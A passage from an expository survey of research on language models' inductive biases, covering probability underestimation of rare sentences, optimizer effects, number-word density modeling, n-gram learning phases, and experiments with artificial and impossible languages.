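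LeBrun and colleagues wanted a source that resembles English. They trained GPT2-medium, the second smallest of the four GPT-2 models, from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated whatever it generates at temperature 0.85 as the language to learn. "So what's going to happen?" is one of its sentences. They then trained new networks on 1 million sentences sampled from it: GPT2-small, GPT2-medium, and an LSTM of about the same size as GPT2-small. On another 500,000 sampled sentences, they measured

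error(x) = log Q(x) − log P(x)

where P(x) is the true probability of sentence x and Q(x) is the new network's. A negative error means that the network gives the sentence too little probability.

The networks underestimated the probabilities of most sentences, and the error was larger for sentences with a lower true probability. GPT2-medium did slightly better than GPT2-small, but the difference was usually within the margin of uncertainty. The pattern remained when LeBrun and colleagues started from pretrained GPT-2 models instead of random parameters, and when they based the source on a pretrained model. After about five passes through the training sentences, GPT2-medium gave those sentences, even the rare ones, nearly their true probabilities, but it still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences.

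### Any imperfect model underestimates its source on average

LeBrun and colleagues list the underestimation itself as their first finding, but on average it could not have come out otherwise. Averaged over the source's own output, the error is

Σ P(x) [log Q(x) − log P(x)] = −D(P‖Q)

This average is negative for every model that differs from the source. The weather model from the first section overestimates the probability of "sun rain" by a factor of 2 (an error of +1 bit) and underestimates that of "sun sun" by a factor of 1.5 (−0.585 bits). Because the source produces "sun sun" three times as often as "sun rain", the average error over all notes is −0.094 bits, the negative of the KL divergence.

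This identity does not imply the larger error on rarer sentences, since in the weather example the model overrates only the rarest note. The result is still ambiguous, because the average of a logarithm falls when the errors are more scattered. Suppose two sentences are equally rare, and a model gives one 1.5 times its true probability and the other 0.5 times. Their total probability is right, but their average error is −0.21 bits. Rare sentences as a group might therefore have roughly the right total probability, with large errors in both directions on individual sentences.

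Averaging the ratio Q(x)/P(x) itself over sampled sentences of similar rarity would distinguish these cases, since that average estimates the group's total probability under the model divided by its true total. A few sentences with very large ratios would dominate the average, so it would require a large sample. LeBrun and colleagues report only the average of the ratio's logarithm.

### Rare sentences and long sentences

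A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls with length. Among the samples that LeBrun and colleagues print, an ordinary 19-word sentence about wanting to transform one's life has a log-probability of −53.1, which makes it much rarer than the odd fragment "anticipating experience", at −21.7. Errors also accumulate over more tokens in a long sentence, so length alone could make a model's estimates look worse for rare sentences.

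LeBrun and colleagues tested part of this explanation and found that the error grew more than proportionally with sentence length. A constant average error per token can't fully explain this, because it would give a sentence of 40 tokens only twice the error of one with 20. But they did not compare common and rare sentences of the same length. Long sentences may have a larger error per token because they are rare, or because later tokens have longer and more varied contexts, which are harder to learn.

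Length also complicates their comparison of more and less predictable languages. They sampled from the source at four temperatures between 0.70 and 1.15 and trained GPT2-medium on 1 million sentences from each version. The error was larger for the lower-temperature, more predictable languages at almost every level of sentence probability. They conclude that language models tend to spread probability too evenly. However, equally probable sentences tend to be longer in the more predictable languages. The trained models had perplexities of 11.6 at temperature 0.70 and 290.7 at 1.15, so a sentence with a log-probability of −50 has roughly 20 tokens in the first language and 9 in the second. The extra tokens may account for some of the difference in error.

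Svete and colleagues avoided this problem by giving all their random n-gram sources the same expected text length of 40 symbols. They also found that transformers did better on sources with higher entropy, but the effect was small. In a regression on standardized variables, entropy had a coefficient of −0.05, compared with 0.63 for the n of the source.

### Why more text stopped helping

To test whether the models had seen too little text, LeBrun and colleagues trained GPT2-medium, GPT2-large and an LSTM on 30 million sentences, using 500,000 new ones in each of 60 rounds. For most of the distribution, the error on new sentences moved toward zero at first, then levelled off below it. The transformers reduced the error much more efficiently than the LSTM.

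A limit on what the network can represent cannot explain this plateau for GPT2-medium, because the source is itself a GPT2-medium. The source's temperature only divides the scores by 0.85, and a network can do the same by rescaling its final normalization step. So some parameter setting has zero error, but training did not find it. The run had about 234,000 updates, and a longer one might have got closer. LeBrun and colleagues also halved the learning rate whenever the loss on held-out sentences rose, and smaller steps alone can flatten a learning curve.

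The optimizer may also contribute. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyzes how Adam treats a rare token. Each step without the token lowers its score slightly, and each step with it raises the score sharply. Under plain gradient descent, these updates balance when the predicted probability equals the token's frequency. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which is largest just after the token has appeared, so it shrinks the upward updates more than the downward ones. The updates then balance at a probability below the true frequency, and neither longer training nor a lower learning rate corrects this.

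The size of the error depends on κ, the average number of steps between appearances divided by the length of Adam's memory. For a token that appears at regular intervals, and a version of Adam without momentum, Kar derives the predicted probability as a fraction of the true one:

κ / (2(e^(κ/2) − 1))

This is 0.77 when κ is 1 and 0.03 when κ is 10. Kar's simulations gave an even larger error at high κ when tokens appeared at random intervals.

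Kar also trained a small network on a source of 2,048 tokens in which each token depends only on the one before. When the optimizer had a memory of about 20 steps, the network gave tokens expected less than once in 20 batches a probability that was, on geometric average, about a fifteenth of their true frequency. With a memory of about 1,000 steps, the figure was 94%. Plain gradient descent with momentum, which has no such bias, reached 80% because its training was incomplete, so the 94% cannot be distinguished from no bias.

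LeBrun and colleagues do not state how long Adam's memory was in their runs, but with the common default of about 1,000 steps, this mechanism would explain little of their plateau. Kar expects it to affect only extremely rare tokens in large-scale pretraining, where each batch contains millions of tokens. The mechanism also lowers the probability of tokens that never occur, so it cannot explain why models give garbled text too much probability.

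### Where the missing probability goes

Both distributions add up to 1, so a model that underestimates some texts must overestimate others. LeBrun and colleagues looked for overestimated texts by applying 30 random edits, one after another, to each of their 500,000 test sentences. Each edit swapped two tokens or deleted, inserted or replaced one. They computed the probability of all 15 million edited strings under the source and under the GPT2-medium trained on 30 million sentences. After a few edits, the model's estimates were about right on average. After more edits, it gave the strings too much probability, even when they were at least as probable under the source as unedited sentences that it underestimated. Strings of randomly chosen tokens gave the same result.

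LeBrun and colleagues' strongest finding is that the model overestimates the probability of garbled strings on average. Scattered errors cannot explain this, because they lower the average log-probability. The total probability the model gives to garbled strings remains unknown, because the researchers measured the error for each string separately. A string with a log-probability of −200 could receive a million times its true probability and still add almost nothing to the total, but there are so many such strings that their combined probability could be large.

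A model may also misplace probability on text that doesn't look garbled. A tokenizer splits any given text in one fixed way, but other token sequences can usually spell the same text, such as "s" followed by "un" instead of "sun". *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that a softmax model gives each of these alternative sequences a nonzero, typically small, probability, although its training text never contains them.

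### Learning a distribution over number words

Measuring the total is easier in a language with a strict grammar, where a program can recognize every malformed text. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) used the numbers from zero to two million written in words, such as "forty six thousand seven hundred and seven". For each experiment, they assigned each number a probability, drew a sample one tenth the size of the language, and trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on that sample.

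The trained model wrote malformed numbers about 0.5% of the time. Ranga and colleagues repeated the training on 33%, 50% and 100% of the language, each time for the same number of steps, and the error rate hardly changed. Gaps in the training sample therefore cannot be the main cause of these errors, since a model trained on every valid number still made them.

They then tested how well the model learned five distributions. In two of these, P(x) is proportional to 1 + sin(2πx/T), with a period T of 3 or 10. The table gives their estimates of the KL divergence at the first and last saved checkpoints.

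| Target distribution | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all numbers equally likely) | 0.2282 | 0.0038 |
| Linear (probability rises with the number) | 0.3874 | 0.0290 |
| Wave with period 10 | 0.4274 | 0.0070 |
| Wave with period 3 | 0.6880 | 0.7323 |
| Binomial (clustered around one million) | 82.07 | 24.86 |

The model learned the wave with period 10 but not the one with period 3. With period 10, a number's probability depends only on its last digit, which can be read from its final word. For example, "one hundred and twelve" and "one hundred and thirty two" both have 2 as their last digit. With period 3, the probability depends on the remainder after division by 3, and numbers with a remainder of 1 are 14 times as likely as those with a remainder of 2. The remainder depends on the sum of all the digits, and raising any digit by 1 changes the remainder, so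 this is a highly sensitive function in the sense of the previous section. The model instead assigned about the same probability to neighboring numbers.

The network, the language and the amount of training text were the same in both cases, so the pattern caused the difference in results. Such a distortion can go unnoticed because every number the failed model writes looks normal.

### A divergence estimate that fails at large distances

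The KL divergences in the table may be biased. Ranga and colleagues estimated them by averaging ½(log P(x) − log Q(x))², which varies less from sample to sample than log P(x) − log Q(x), the quantity that the definition of KL divergence suggests averaging. They call this estimator unbiased and cite a blog post as its source, but Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes it as "good (though biased)".

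To see why it works when the distributions are close, let u = log P(x) − log Q(x), using natural logarithms. If the model gives probability only to texts that the source can produce, the average of e^(−u) = Q(x)/P(x) over the source's output is exactly 1. For small u, e^(−u) is approximately 1 − u + u²/2, so the average of u must be close to the average of u²/2. The approximation fails for large u.

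A calculation that Ranga and colleagues do not make shows the size of the problem. Suppose a model has learned nothing about the wave with period 3 and gives all numbers the same probability. Its true KL divergence is 0.298. The squared estimator returns 0.211 if the test numbers come from the target distribution and 0.738 if they are drawn evenly from the whole language. Ranga and colleagues report 0.7323, which is very close to 0.738. This suggests that they tested on evenly drawn numbers and that their model had learned nothing about remainders. If so, the slight rise between the two checkpoints is no reason to think that further training did harm.

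For the binomial distribution, the same ignorant model would have a true divergence of 6.5, but the squared estimator would return 21.6 on numbers drawn from the target. The reported value of 24.86 is even higher, although the published plots show the learned distribution following the target closely, so this value is too unreliable to compare with the others. Ranga and colleagues attribute it to KL divergence's sensitivity to probabilities near zero and recommend judging this case by the plot.

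The estimator also misses probability that a model places on malformed numbers. If a model puts 99.5% of its probability on the valid numbers, in the correct proportions, and the rest on malformed ones, its true divergence is 0.005, but the squared estimator returns about 0.00001. The very low value for the uniform distribution may therefore somewhat understate the true divergence.

Because the language has only 2,000,001 valid numbers, one could avoid these problems by summing over all of them. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) calculates the divergence this way for short strings from a small artificial source.

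### Why "one" is too probable

Ranga and colleagues found that even when the model learned a distribution well overall, it gave far too much probability to some small numbers, specifically those from one to ten and multiples of ten. "One" was the furthest above its true probability. The excess also appeared in a model that had seen every number exactly once. The researchers noticed that these numbers often occur inside longer ones, as "one" does in "one hundred and six", and called this a bias towards common substrings.

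That describes which numbers are affected but not how the error arises. One possibility, which Ranga and colleagues do not propose, is that the model partly predicts the end of a number from the last word alone. To write "one", the model has to choose "one" as the first word and then stop. The language contains 1,101,101 numbers that begin with "one":

- 1 itself
- 100 numbers from 100 to 199
- 1,000 numbers from 1,000 to 1,999
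- 100,000 numbers from 100,000 to 199,999
- 1,000,000 numbers from 1,000,000 to 1,999,999

Only the first of these stops there, so the correct probability of stopping is about 9 in 10 million. But the word "one" occurs 1.76 million times in the whole language, and 180,000 of those occurrences end a number ("twenty one", "three hundred and one"). Someone who looked only at the last word would therefore estimate the probability of stopping at 10.2%.

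Suppose the model's probability of stopping after an initial "one" is a weighted average, with 99.99% of the weight on the correct value and 0.01% on this two-word statistic, which depends only on the last word. The model would then give "one" alone about 12 times its true probability. Training would hardly correct this error, because the error takes only about 0.001% of the probability away from the right continuations.

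The same counts for other numbers give a rough test of the idea. The last column shows how many times too high the stopping probability would be if the model relied only on the last word.

| Number | Correct probability of stopping | Based on the last word alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 1 in 1,101,101 | 10.2% | 113,000 |
| two | 1 in 101,102 | 23.7% | 23,900 |
| eleven | 1 in 1,001 | 50% | 500 |
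| twenty | 1 in 10,010 | 5% | 500 |
| twenty one | 1 in 1,001 | 10.2% | 102 |
| one hundred | 1 in 100,100 | 0.5% | 500 |

The ratios fit several of the observations. "One" comes out highest, the other single digits come next, and "twenty" is above "twenty one". But the ratios also put "eleven" level with "twenty", although Ranga and colleagues do not list the numbers from eleven to nineteen among those that stand out. They also put "one hundred" level with "twenty", although "one hundred" was much more probable in the experiment than the other multiples of ten. A simple count of substrings does not explain this last result either, since "one hundred" and "twenty" each occur 400,000 times in the language. Ranga and colleagues point instead to the word "hundred", which is in nearly every number. So the leak is at best part of the explanation.

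An experiment could separate the two ideas by removing all the numbers that end in "one", except 1 itself. This would eliminate fewer than a fifth of the occurrences of the word, so a bias towards common substrings should remain nearly as strong. If the two-word statistic causes the excess, the excess should mostly disappear.

Whatever its cause, the bias barely affects the overall divergence, because the numbers from one to one hundred make up only 0.005% of the uniform distribution. Models of English might similarly assign too much probability to short texts that often occur inside longer ones. For this reason, Ranga and colleagues warn against inferring people's preferences directly from a model's probabilities.

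### When counting beats a transformer

Transformers did much worse than counting at n = 6 on Svete and colleagues' n-gram sources with arbitrary next-symbol probabilities, as the previous section described. The results for smaller n show how this gap develops as n increases. The fourth column is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the training text's roughly 2 million symbols by the number of possible histories.

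| n | Symbols in the alphabet | Possible histories | Training symbols per history | KL, counting | KL, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 250,000 | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 125,000 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 8 | 512 | 3,900 | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 16 | 4,096 | 490 | 1.86 | 10.98 |
| 6 | 8 | 32,768 | 61 | 3.04 | 67.06 |
| 6 | 16 | 1,048,576 | 2 | 50.35 | 86.38 |

Some entries in this table are negative, although a true KL divergence cannot be, because Svete and colleagues estimated it from 30,000 sampled strings. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that the usual sampling estimate is noisy enough to fall below zero. Differences of about 1 in the table therefore mean little. At n = 2 the two methods perform equally well. At n = 4 the transformer does worse than the other method once the alphabet grows to 16 symbols, even though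 each history still has hundreds of examples on average.

At n = 6 with eight symbols, the transformer's score of 67 is so poor that it may have learned almost nothing about the next symbol. A rough calculation from the recipe for generating the sources suggests that a model giving all eight symbols equal probability would score about 55 with natural logarithms, or 79 with base-2 logarithms. Svete and colleagues do not state which they used, but the transformer's score lies between these two figures.

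It is less clear that inductive bias is to blame. Svete and colleagues trained each transformer for fewer than 4,000 updates (ten passes over 50,000 strings in batches of 128), about a sixtieth as many as in the longest runs by LeBrun and colleagues. With more training, the transformers might have learned more of the arbitrary probabilities. Even if so, their slowness would be a bias in practice, because real training runs also stop before models learn the slowest patterns.

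When a shared formula determines the probabilities, whether counting or transformers do better depends on the number of histories and how much they share. At n = 4, counting did as well as the transformers or slightly better. At n = 8 with 256 symbols, counting had a divergence of 67.64 and transformers 16.89. Svete and colleagues also built sources with less sharing, in which each symbol has a separate effect on the next one for every position it can occupy. On these sources, at n = 12 with 256 symbols, transformers did only modestly better, with a divergence of 118.36 against 141.89 for counting.

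The best transformers used a form of attention that can ignore irrelevant positions completely, which affects how far these results apply to ordinary language models. On the shared-formula sources with n = 12 and 256 symbols, using ordinary attention raised the transformers' divergence from 33.99 to 47.79, still well below that of counting.

The counting methods had the advantage of being given the correct n. Nobody knows a correct n for English, and there probably isn't one. When Svete and colleagues set n to 2 instead of 4 on shared-formula sources, the divergence of the counting methods rose from between 2 and 5 to between 77 and 88. Even the smallest transformers, with a single layer and a single head, had divergences between 3 and 8.

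### From small languages to large models

No one seems to have published a replication of these experiments with much larger models. The largest network tested was GPT2-large, from 2019. Size made little difference within the range that LeBrun and colleagues tested. After training on 30 million sentences, GPT2-medium had a perplexity of 21.60 on the artificial language and GPT2-large had 21.32. But these two models are too similar in size to show what a network hundreds of times larger would do.

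The closest evidence from models trained on natural language concerns a different task. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested models on texts whose numbers imply what the probabilities should be. All the models were miscalibrated, generally more so than simple baselines. Their probabilities also shifted with word choice, word order, and how common the numbers were. That resembles the excess probability of "one", but the cause could be different. A model that has learned the frequencies in its corpus perfectly can still fail this test if it does not work out what the numbers imply.

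Artificial languages also differ from English in ways that could make the errors smaller or larger. LeBrun and colleagues expected their source to be comparatively easy to learn because it belongs to the same family of networks as the models they trained on it, and they suspected that it was less structured than real language. The arbitrary n-gram models are probably harder to learn than English in one important respect, because nothing learned about one history helps with another. The size of an error in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to its size in a commercial model.

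A larger version of the experiment by LeBrun and colleagues would take a lot of computation but would be straightforward. A developer could use an openly released model as the source, train networks of several sizes on its output, and measure their errors at fixed sentence length. The developer could also sample from the trained networks and compute the probability of each sample under the source. This would show how much of their output the source would almost never produce, which the edited sentences in the original experiment could not show.

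## Which patterns are learned first, and which languages are learned best

Researchers can look for inductive bias without knowing the true probabilities of the training text. They can save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and see which statistics of the corpus each copy matches. They can also train the same kind of network on several languages and compare how well it learns them.

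### Single words, then pairs

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four networks on books and Wikipedia articles. Two, an LSTM and a GPT-2 with 108 million parameters, predicted each token from the ones before it. The other two, BERT (a transformer) and a bidirectional LSTM, filled in missing tokens from the text on both sides. At about 200 points during training, Chang and Bergen measured the KL divergence of each model from two reference distributions. The unigram distribution assigns each token a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus, whatever the context. The bigram distribution depends only on the adjacent tokens.

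In all four networks, the divergence from the unigram distribution fell early in training and then rose. The divergence from the bigram distribution also fell, at first mainly because the two reference distributions resemble each other. They are 3.86 bits apart on average for the models that read in one direction, so a model that had learned only unigram frequencies would be about that far from the bigram distribution. But the bigram divergence kept falling after the unigram divergence had started to rise, and only later rose too.

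The upturns in divergence are the evidence of bias. Partway through training, the models' predictions were closer to the simple statistics than they were at the end, so the divergence fell below its final level and then rose. Any good model's predictions will resemble word frequencies to some extent, because frequent words are often the right answer. If that were the only reason for the resemblance, the divergence would fall to its final level and stay there.

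This early stage can make some predictions worse. A model that guesses evenly among some 30,000 tokens gives each a surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability) of 14.9 bits. If a word makes up one millionth of the corpus, a model that predicts from frequency alone gives it 19.9 bits. Chang and Bergen saw the surprisal of "lollipop" rise above its chance level in this way. The average loss still falls, because predictions improve for words like "the", which occur much more often. Frequency explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned a word, compared with 1% in children.

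### Why simple statistics might come first

Image classifiers show a similar order. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that such networks first rely on averages and on correlations between pairs of inputs, and use more complicated statistics only later. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, give an intuition for this. For a single input x with average μ, one can write the expected loss L as

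E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ)/2 × E[(x − μ)²] + L‴(μ)/6 × E[(x − μ)³] + …

Each term after the first multiplies a moment of the data (an average of some power of x − μ) by a derivative of the loss. The terms' divisors grow quickly (2, 6, 24 and so on), so the low-order moments should matter most at the start, before training has fitted the derivatives to the data. This argument makes the conclusion plausible but does not prove it.

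Belrose and colleagues apply the idea to text by proving that n-gram statistics are also moments. For example, each note from the weather source in the first section can be encoded as a list of zeros and ones that shows whether the first word is "sun", whether the second word is "sun", and the same for "rain". The product of the first two entries is 1 only for the note "sun sun", so its average is 0.375, the frequency of that 2-gram. A model that learns low-order moments first therefore learns short n-grams first.

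They tested this on Pythia, a family of openly released transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They built unigram and bigram models from the training corpus, generated long texts from each, and measured the loss of every Pythia checkpoint on these texts. The loss fell to a low point after 64 to 256 training steps, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. By the low point, Pythia had seen more than 100 million tokens, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain why it relied on such simple statistics.

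In the 12-billion-parameter model, later checkpoints predicted the artificial texts better towards the end of each text than near the beginning. By then the model could adapt to the strange statistics within a single text, an ability called in-context learning. The second fall therefore does not mean that the models went back to predicting ordinary text from word pairs. The smallest models got worse again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that small networks lack the capacity to keep the early statistics alongside what they learn later. Different random seeds produced nearly the same curves.

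### The same phases in three architectures

GPT-2 and BERT start training with random codes for token positions, so their design does not favor adjacent tokens. Chang and Bergen therefore suggested that the unigram and bigram stages may come from the task of predicting words rather than from the architecture.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) test this more directly in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained a Pythia transformer and two newer kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV, on the same web text in the same order. Mamba and RWKV carry a running memory through the text, as an LSTM does, whereas a transformer uses attention. They trained each architecture from six random seeds and saved 73 checkpoints per run, for a total of 1,314. They also included existing checkpoints of the larger Pythia models and of GPT-2 replications.

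For some 78,000 words in sentences that none of the models had trained on, they predicted each model's log-probability from three quantities:

- the word's frequency
- its 5-gram probability, which is its probability after the four preceding words according to corpus counts
- the similarity in meaning between the word and its context

In every model, the weight on frequency rose first. It then fell while the weight on the 5-gram probability rose, and then both levelled off. When the weight on frequency peaked, the three quantities together explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in log-probability, depending on the model. The 98% figure therefore describes a model that had learned little beyond word frequencies. The share of variance explained then dropped, most in the largest models, but it stayed above half at every checkpoint after the first 32 to 128 steps.

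The models seem to keep some reliance on frequency after this phase. Even late in training, frequency had a positive weight after the regression accounted for 5-gram probability, and Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the models give frequent words too much probability. That would be a distortion, consistent with the idea in the previous section that a trace of two-word statistics makes "one" too probable. But a perfect model might show the same positive weight, because the 5-gram estimate can be poor. Many five-word runs in new sentences never occur in the corpus, so the estimate falls back on shorter runs, and frequency can then add information about the true probability. Applying the regression to a source with known probabilities, such as the one LeBrun and colleagues used, could show whether frequency keeps a positive weight there too.

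The comparison between model sizes is more reliable because it uses the same words and 5-gram estimates for all the Pythia models. Smaller models kept more weight on frequency and put less on 5-gram probability.

### How well n-gram rules describe a trained transformer

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) asked how often a simple rule would pick the same next token as a transformer. He trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each rule keeps some of the last few tokens, ignores others, and treats others as wildcards that match any token, then looks up what followed matching passages in the training data. With seven tokens of context, there are 378 different rules.

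For each prediction, he chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether the rule and the transformer had the same top token. The table shows the percentage of predictions on new stories for which they did. "Backoff" is a single fixed procedure that uses the longest run of recent tokens found in the training data.

| Tokens of context | Backoff | Best rule using an unbroken run | Best of all rules |
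|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| 5 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 68.8 |
| 7 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 78.0 |

With a different measure of closeness, the highest figure was 79%, and in a similar experiment on Wikipedia it was 68%. These figures depend on hindsight, because choosing the rule requires knowing what the transformer predicted. Only the backoff column shows how well one could predict the transformer's top token in advance. Nguyen therefore calls his rules a description of the model and not an explanation. Matching top tokens also gives no information about the tail, where LeBrun and colleagues found the largest errors.

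The model learned patterns in the same order as in the other studies. During training, its probabilities first approached those of all the rules, then moved away from rules with up to four tokens of context but kept approaching rules with six or seven.

Nguyen also trained the model five times, each with the data in a different order. Where the five runs agreed, an n-gram rule usually described their predictions well, even after contexts that were rare in the training data. Errors shared by all five runs are not random, and they may often be reasonable n-gram predictions made in contexts where a different prediction is correct.

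### Is repetition an early habit?

*Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (Guan and Huang, 2023) argues that repetition is another simple pattern that models learn early. Guan and Huang trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, making 100 passes over 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens each. They called a prediction repetitive if the model's top token had already occurred in the passage. Early in training, about 90% of predictions were repetitive, even when the preceding text was written by humans, and this share fell as training went on. Accuracy also improved faster at positions where the correct token was a repeat.

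The unigram phase could produce the 90% figure without any tendency to copy. Suppose a model has learned only word frequencies and predicts "the" everywhere, and "the" makes up 5% of the text. The first "the" appears after about 20 tokens on average, and every prediction after that counts as repetitive, or about 96% of the positions in a 512-token passage. A better test of copying would use rare words and measure whether a word's predicted probability rises once it has appeared.

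Another problem with looking only at the top token is that, as with greedy decoding, even a perfect model's top token can be a repeat far more often than the tokens in the real text are.

Guan and Huang found that the loss on held-out text was lowest around step 1,500, when the model still predicted far more repeats than the real text contained. Further training brought the repetition rate close to that of the real text, but by then the model had memorized its small training set, and its output fitted the prompt poorly. Developers who stop training when the held-out loss is lowest may therefore keep an early bias toward repetition that longer training would have removed.

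They also tried to train away the tendency to repeat. Wherever an early checkpoint wrongly predicted a repeat, they added its scores to those of the model being trained, so the model had to learn to offset them. The table shows the percentage of tokens in generated Wikipedia-style text that had occurred within the previous 128 tokens. The figure for human text was 46.3%.

| Decoding | Ordinary training | Special training |
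|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 83.3 | 62.5 |
| Top-p, tuned for each model | 48.1 | 45.1 |

The special training reduced repetition a lot under greedy decoding. But with top-p sampling, the ordinary model was already within two percentage points of human text, so most of its excess repetition came from the decoding rule. The improvement is also weak evidence about what causes the repetition, since penalizing wrong repeats should reduce them whatever the cause.

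### One set of sentences in 64 word orders

The studies so far follow models through training on English. To find out whether a network learns some languages better than others, researchers have to change the language and keep everything else the same. Comparing English with Japanese would not isolate the effect of word order, because the languages also differ in many other ways and their texts have different contents.

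*Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (White and Cotterell, 2021) solved this problem with invented words and a small grammar that has six switches. One switch sets whether the subject comes before or after the verb phrase, and another sets whether the object comes before or after the verb. The other four set the order within relative clauses, prepositional phrases, clauses like "that the cat eats", and adjective-noun pairs. The possible settings give 64 languages, including rough equivalents of English, Japanese and Spanish. Each sentence has a version in all 64 languages that uses the same words.

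They trained ten transformers and ten LSTMs on each language. The LSTMs reached nearly the same perplexity on all 64, while the transformers did clearly better on some word orders than on others. How well the transformers did on a word order did not match how common it is in human languages. They did about as well with the order object, verb, subject, which is very rare, as with subject, object, verb, which is the most common. Human languages also tend to put the main word of a phrase consistently first or consistently last, but the transformers did not generally do better on languages with this consistency.

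The languages are about equally predictable, which is an important strength of this design. Even a perfect learner has a higher loss on a source with higher entropy, so a difference in loss between two languages is not in itself a sign of bias. Reordering the words within sentences leaves the entropy unchanged as long as no two different sentences become identical. Some of the 64 orders probably make a few sentences identical, but the LSTMs' similar results across the orders suggest that this has little effect.

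The main weakness is that each model trained on only 8,000 sentences. The transformers may have needed more examples for some word orders than for others, so with enough text, the differences between the orders could shrink or disappear.

### Languages that people could not learn

The linguist Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn impossible languages, which no human could acquire, as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by altering English text in various ways and training GPT-2 small on each altered language, with five random seeds. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. In a second experiment, a marker for singular or plural came either directly after the verb or four tokens later. The models learned the nearby marker better, as measured by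 how low a probability they gave to sentences that broke the rule.

Whether such results reveal a bias depends on how each alteration changes the entropy.

| Alteration | Loss per token of a perfect learner |
|---|---|
| New random word order for every sentence | Higher than for English |
| One fixed reordering for each sentence length | Same |
| All sentences reversed | Same |
| Marker moved four tokens to the right | Same |
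| Every sentence written four times in a row | About a quarter |

A random order adds uncertainty: ten different tokens can stand in 10! orders, which adds 21.8 bits per sentence, or 2.2 bits per token. This language had the highest perplexities in Kallini and colleagues' experiment, and it would also have been the hardest for a perfect learner. The fixed reorderings had the next highest. They add no entropy, because anyone who knows the rule can restore the English sentence, so the extra loss must come from what the network failed to learn with the text and training time it had.

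The last row shows the opposite problem. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) mention this repeated English as an absurd example of a language that does not exist but is little help in understanding how humans learn. A model should reach a very low loss on it, because three of the four copies are entirely predictable.

### Why nearby words help

Human languages tend to keep words that predict each other close together, a property linguists call information locality. Kallini and colleagues included alterations that weaken this property, such as moving every second token of a sentence to the end, which separates all neighbors.

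A small example shows why this could matter for a network that learns short n-grams first. Suppose a language consists of four-letter texts of the form x x y y, where x and y are each "a" or "b" with equal probability. The alteration turns these texts into x y x y. Both languages have an entropy of 2 bits per text. The table gives the lowest possible loss, in bits per text, for a model that knows each letter's position but can use only a few of the letters before it.

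| Previous letters used | x x y y | x y x y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

A network that is still in its bigram phase would do much better on the first language, but this advantage would disappear once the network could use two previous letters. A difference measured early in training may therefore reflect the order in which the network learns patterns and be absent from the finished model. The difference might last longer in real text, because separating neighbors in long sentences puts them many tokens apart.

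### Conflicting results and objections

Ziv and colleagues repeated the experiment in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, with six alterations. They found that GPT-2 learned most of the altered languages as easily as the originals, and some more easily. All six alterations were reversible, so none made the text inherently less predictable, unlike the random order that Kallini and colleagues used.

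That cannot be the whole reason for the disagreement, since fixed reorderings also gave high perplexities in the earlier study. The choice of tokens may be another cause. Kallini and colleagues split "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", and their reorderings could scatter these pieces across the sentence. Ziv and colleagues appear to have used whole words. Pieces of a word predict each other strongly, so scattering them would destroy more information locality than moving whole words does. The training texts also differed, and Ziv and colleagues seem to have trained only one model per condition, since they report about 81 hours of computing at about one hour per experiment, which matches nine datasets in each of nine languages.

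They also asked whether perplexity separates real languages as a group from altered ones. Perplexity varied much more between languages than between a language and its altered versions, which they take as evidence that GPT-2 makes no general distinction between possible and impossible languages. But a perfect learner would show the same pattern, because reversible alterations leave the entropy of a language unchanged, while Finnish and French Wikipedia differ in content, grammar and how much information a single word carries.

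A later study, *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), points the other way. It reports a final loss of 0.83 for the small GPT-2 on natural language, 1.63 on a version with an artificial negation rule, and 1.81 on reversed text. Reversal does not change the entropy of the text, so a gap of this size would indicate a strong bias. However, each condition had only one training run. Also, if the losses are in natural logarithms, 0.83 means a perplexity of only 2.3, which is remarkably low for ordinary English and suggests that the text was very simple or that the model had seen it many times.

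Other replies question what such experiments can prove. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the impossible languages that are hard for models to learn are simply more complex or more random than English. Random word order is hard to learn because it is random, and fixed reorderings may be hard because the network has to learn a separate arbitrary order for every sentence length. A general preference for simple rules could then produce the difference without any specific affinity for human language. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) objects that the ranking of languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary, because no explicit measure of rule violations supports it.

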